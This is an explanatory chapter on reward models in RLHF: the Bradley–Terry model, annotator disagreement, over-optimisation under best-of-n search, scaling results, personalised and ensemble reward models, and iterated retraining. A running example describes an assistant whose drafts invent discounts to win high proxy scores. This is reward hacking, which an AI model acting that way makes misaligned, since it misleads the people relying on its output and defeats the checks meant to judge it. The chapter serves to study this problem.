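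In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score higher. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model.

### The Bradley–Terry model

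Most reward models assume that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logistic rule applied to scores. The loss for one comparison is the log loss:

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,\text{chosen})-r(x,\text{rejected}))}}$$

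*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The logistic update for the purchasing proxy therefore also applies to reward models, but it adjusts the parameters of a large neural network instead of two weights.

As with the manager's offers, the comparisons show only differences in value, so a high score alone doesn't mean a response is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration, and the behaviour of the system trained with it.

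### How often annotators disagree

Annotators who compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed with each other 72% of the time. Random answers would have given 50%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, agreement was 72.6% among the people who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

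Agreement looks lower when annotators can also call a tie. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two experts compared each pair of responses. The experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Many such disagreements may be mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a clear preference.

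Some disagreement depends on who the annotators are. Jha looked at pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of these pairs. People also disagree with themselves. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response 68% of the time.

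In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. In samples of these cases, the most common reason was the length of the responses, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Format and ambiguous prompts were also common reasons, while errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. Most of the disagreement was therefore about taste or interpretation, but the usual training method treats it as noise around a single correct score.

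Using one reward score for all users becomes a problem when an AI system optimises it. Suppose 60% of users prefer formal replies and 40% prefer casual ones. A well-calibrated reward model scores formal replies 0.41 higher, which correctly predicts the 60% preference. But a system that always picks the highest-scoring reply will write formally to everyone. Many reward models also exaggerate the difference in scores. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models predicted about as strong a preference when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response were better at identifying cases where annotators disagreed.

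Disagreement among raters also makes accuracy figures hard to interpret. In *TASTE* (2026), five raters compared each pair of AI-made graphic designs, and on average 74% of the votes went to the majority's choice. Random votes would average 69%, because one side always gets at least three of the five. The paper treats 74% as a ceiling for models. This is roughly the limit for predicting single votes, but a model could predict the majority's choice more often.

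### What happens when a system searches for high scores

Suppose the purchasing assistant writes 100 draft orders and a reward model scores them. All the drafts have a true quality of 5, and each score is the true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be 7.5. The draft with the highest score is no better than the others, and the assistant picks it only because its error is large and positive.

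Afrin and Shihab (2026) bound this effect in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If the errors have variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best of $K$ scores overstates the true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average. With $v = 1$, the bound is 3.03 for 100 drafts, compared with the actual 2.51. It rises only to 4.29 for 10,000 drafts, so this kind of error grows slowly.

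Search is useful when the drafts differ in true quality. If true quality and the reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, which is about as often as annotators agree with each other. The best-scoring draft of 100 then has a score 3.55 above average and a true quality 1.77 above average, so half of the apparent gain is real and the other half is error.

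Now suppose that one draft in 100 invents a discount. The reward model can't check discounts, so it scores such a draft 10 above average, although its true quality is 2 below average. Accuracy on random pairs drops only from 75% to about 74%, which a held-out test could easily miss. The effect on the chosen draft is much larger:

| Drafts compared | True quality, ordinary errors only | True quality, with invented discounts | Score, with invented discounts |
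|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −0.62 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −2.00 | 10.0 |

When the assistant picks the highest-scoring of ten drafts, it usually finds a good one. With 100 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains an invented discount, and if one does, the assistant picks it. Searching more drafts keeps raising the score but makes the result worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

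### The experiment with a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

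The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 for the best of 100. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. If they were 1 and 0.2, the gold score would peak at $d$ = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 responses. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

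Gao and colleagues attribute the shape to two effects. The first is selection for independent error, which reduces the gain but can't by itself make the gold score fall, as the table's column for ordinary errors shows. The second is error on outputs unlike the training data, which they think is the main cause of the fall. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

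Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons withstood more optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimising against them gained very little. That threshold applies to networks that score free text on any subject. A purchasing proxy with two weights has much less to learn, so twenty choices can still be useful.

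The gold model gave consistent labels, whereas people disagree and can be fooled. The experiment therefore measured only the gap between the proxy and the labels. Gao and colleagues point out that it did not address the further gap between the labels and what people want.

### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits the gain. In their model, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. However the system uses the comparisons, its average gain is at most

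$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original outputs, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. With $p$ = 0.01 and no limit on divergence, the gain is at most 0.82σ for 20 comparisons, 2.73σ for 2,000, and 4.07σ for 200,000. The formula implies that a developer should increase $K$ no faster than the logarithm of $M$, because a system that diverges further than the data support risks over-optimisation.

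Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. A curve with no threshold at 2,000 comparisons fitted ten reward models of the smallest size well, although only about three of them could have been trained on fewer than 2,000. Gao's threshold may therefore be specific to the older models.

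They also repeated the test with noisy labels, which differed from the noiseless ones in 33.6% of cases, and found the same slow growth. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing labels at random gradually lowered reward models' benchmark scores. Shifting the ratings systematically hardly changed the scores, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

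These results are reassuring only about some kinds of noise. If everyone prefers A but 20% of the labels are wrong at random, log loss is lowest when the reward model gives A a probability of 0.80, so it still ranks A first. But if a confident false answer fools 60% of annotators, the loss is lowest when the model prefers the false answer, and more labels from the same annotators won't correct this. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly argues that where wrong labels are very likely, they dominate the updates, and the model fits them instead of the true preference.

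### Reward models for one person

A separate score for each user would solve the problem of formal and casual replies if there were enough data to learn each one. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) use a form of partial pooling that splits each user's reward function into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, and penalises large deviations.

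On one dataset, 200 users had typically made 225 comparisons each. The shared part predicted new comparisons about three percentage points more accurately than a general reward model, but removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For 60 new users, fitting a personal part to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even fitting it to 50 didn't improve accuracy. The personal parts didn't help on a second dataset either.

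The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. For simulated users with conflicting tastes, personal reward functions were right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a shared one. The method also found an artificial preference that the researchers added to the real data. Eldagla and colleagues accept that real preferences could be weaker or take a form that the method can't represent. The large disagreements between annotators may also depend more on the prompt or the day than on lasting differences between people.

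Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting error behind the good results of an earlier method, LoRe. Its released code stored the preferred responses as plain text and the rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. After the researchers corrected the format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 0.98 to 0.59.

Other 2026 results are mixed. The best model scored below 76% in every domain of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge responses for a particular user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared several personalised reward models with a ranker that used only a profile of the user and no comparisons. The ranker matched most of the reward models, and the best of them beat it only slightly. Ellis and Huang's language model did learn from 13 of a person's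 choices, but those were between similar gambles, which differ in far fewer ways than two pieces of text.

Benchmark accuracy may also be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in a search. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit in which a model's overall agreement with human labels badly overstated its ability to pick the best of four responses to a prompt. Much of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't matter when choosing among responses to the same one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 judgements on each pair of responses, found that reward models' scores matched people's ratings less well when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

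### Several reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed combining several reward models, so that an output can't win by exploiting the errors of just one. How much this helps depends on how similar the errors are. If $J$ models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean score has variance

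$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

In the example of 100 equally good drafts, one model overstated the winner's quality by 2.51. Five models would overstate it by 1.12 if their errors were independent, and by 1.94 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would overstate it by 1.77.

Reward models trained on similar data are likely to share errors. If none of them can check a discount, they will all give high scores to drafts with a made-up one. Afrin and Shihab prove that such an error can't be detected from the scores alone. When every model raises a draft's score by 1, the draft may be better by 1 or the models may all be wrong by 1, and they agree equally well in both cases. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as a call to the supplier.

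Another precaution is to keep the trained system close to the original. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative training at the start can lead to more exploitation of the reward model later, when the system produces outputs unlike those in the training data.

### When an inferior option changes the choice

More comparisons and more reward models don't help if the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't correctly describe how people choose. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a third option, the London trip without coffee, raises the share who choose London with coffee to 40%, even though nobody has a reason to choose the new option.

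Psychologists have observed such context effects in many kinds of choice. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this one. With three options it becomes the softmax rule, which fixes the odds between any two options, so adding a third can only lower the shares of both. Because the model is misspecified, a proxy that fits the 40% will exaggerate how much people like London.

De Peuter and colleagues start from a theory in which context effects are a sensible response to uncertainty. A person has a rough impression of each option's value and can also compare the options one attribute at a time, with occasional mistakes. London with coffee is at least as good as London without it on every attribute. The person treats this as evidence in favour of London with coffee and raises their estimate of its value.

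Calculating the theory's exact choice probabilities takes too long for practical use. The researchers therefore trained one neural network to estimate the values a simulated person would expect, and a second to predict the resulting choices. They call the second network CRCS (Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate). An extended version, LC-CRCS, also lets the options on offer change how much each attribute counts. It borrows this idea from an earlier model called LCL. The table gives the total log loss on held-out human choices, where lower is better:

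| Choices | Bradley–Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts (which is more compact) | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

LC-CRCS reduced the loss by 1–6% compared with Bradley–Terry. Agreement between the inferred values and people's separate rankings of voting districts improved much more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, Bradley–Terry scored 0.16, LCL 0.29 and CRCS 0.62. A better choice rule can therefore matter more for inferring what people value than for predicting their next choice. This result also depended on regularising the model with prior assumptions about the choice process.

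CRCS was also useful with short records. In the property data, the researchers selected up to 25 of a person's choices, one at a time, and predicted the rest. Across 75 people, both versions of CRCS predicted better than the other models at every record length from one to 25 choices. LCL has to learn context effects from the data, whereas CRCS already contains some of them.

The method needs many sets of options for its own training, and De Peuter and colleagues suspect that a shortage of them explains its weaker result on cars. Each trained network works only for a fixed number of options. The method could score language models' responses if someone first described each response as a list of features, but it would ignore how people read and interpret text.

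### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can defend simple reward models by arguing that the models only have to correctly rank the outputs that the system currently produces, not every possible output. If optimisation leads to new kinds of output, people can compare some of these and developers can retrain the reward model.

New comparisons are especially informative when they use drafts found by search. In the earlier example, only 2% of random pairs of drafts include an invented discount, so 20 random pairs would probably contain none. Among 20 drafts that were each selected from 100, about 13 would have one. A manager who reads these drafts will notice the problem at once, and the next reward model can learn from the manager's rejections.

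Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of training a new reward model for each round. If the system covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, the gold score should rise by an extra $\beta d \ln k$. Four rounds would therefore add twice as much as two, but doubling the benefit again would take 16. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

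Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF, again with a gold model in place of people. Under strong optimisation, the gold score fell below zero after one round, but the best methods kept it positive after four. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every method still over-optimised a little.

The most effective method was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Averaging the scores of successive reward models was no better than using only the latest one, although ensembles came close to the best method when the reward models were larger. Restarting each round from the original language model was safest, because a system that had already over-optimised was hard to repair.

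These results support refreshing as a defence against errors that people can recognise. The gold model labelled every new output by the same standard, however strange it was. A real manager might not notice an invented discount until the invoice arrived, and would approve the draft in every round until then. Context effects would also return each time people chose from a list that included an inferior option. Refreshing also takes human attention that the proxy was supposed to save, so it is better suited to a company that can pay annotators for every round than to an assistant working for one busy manager.
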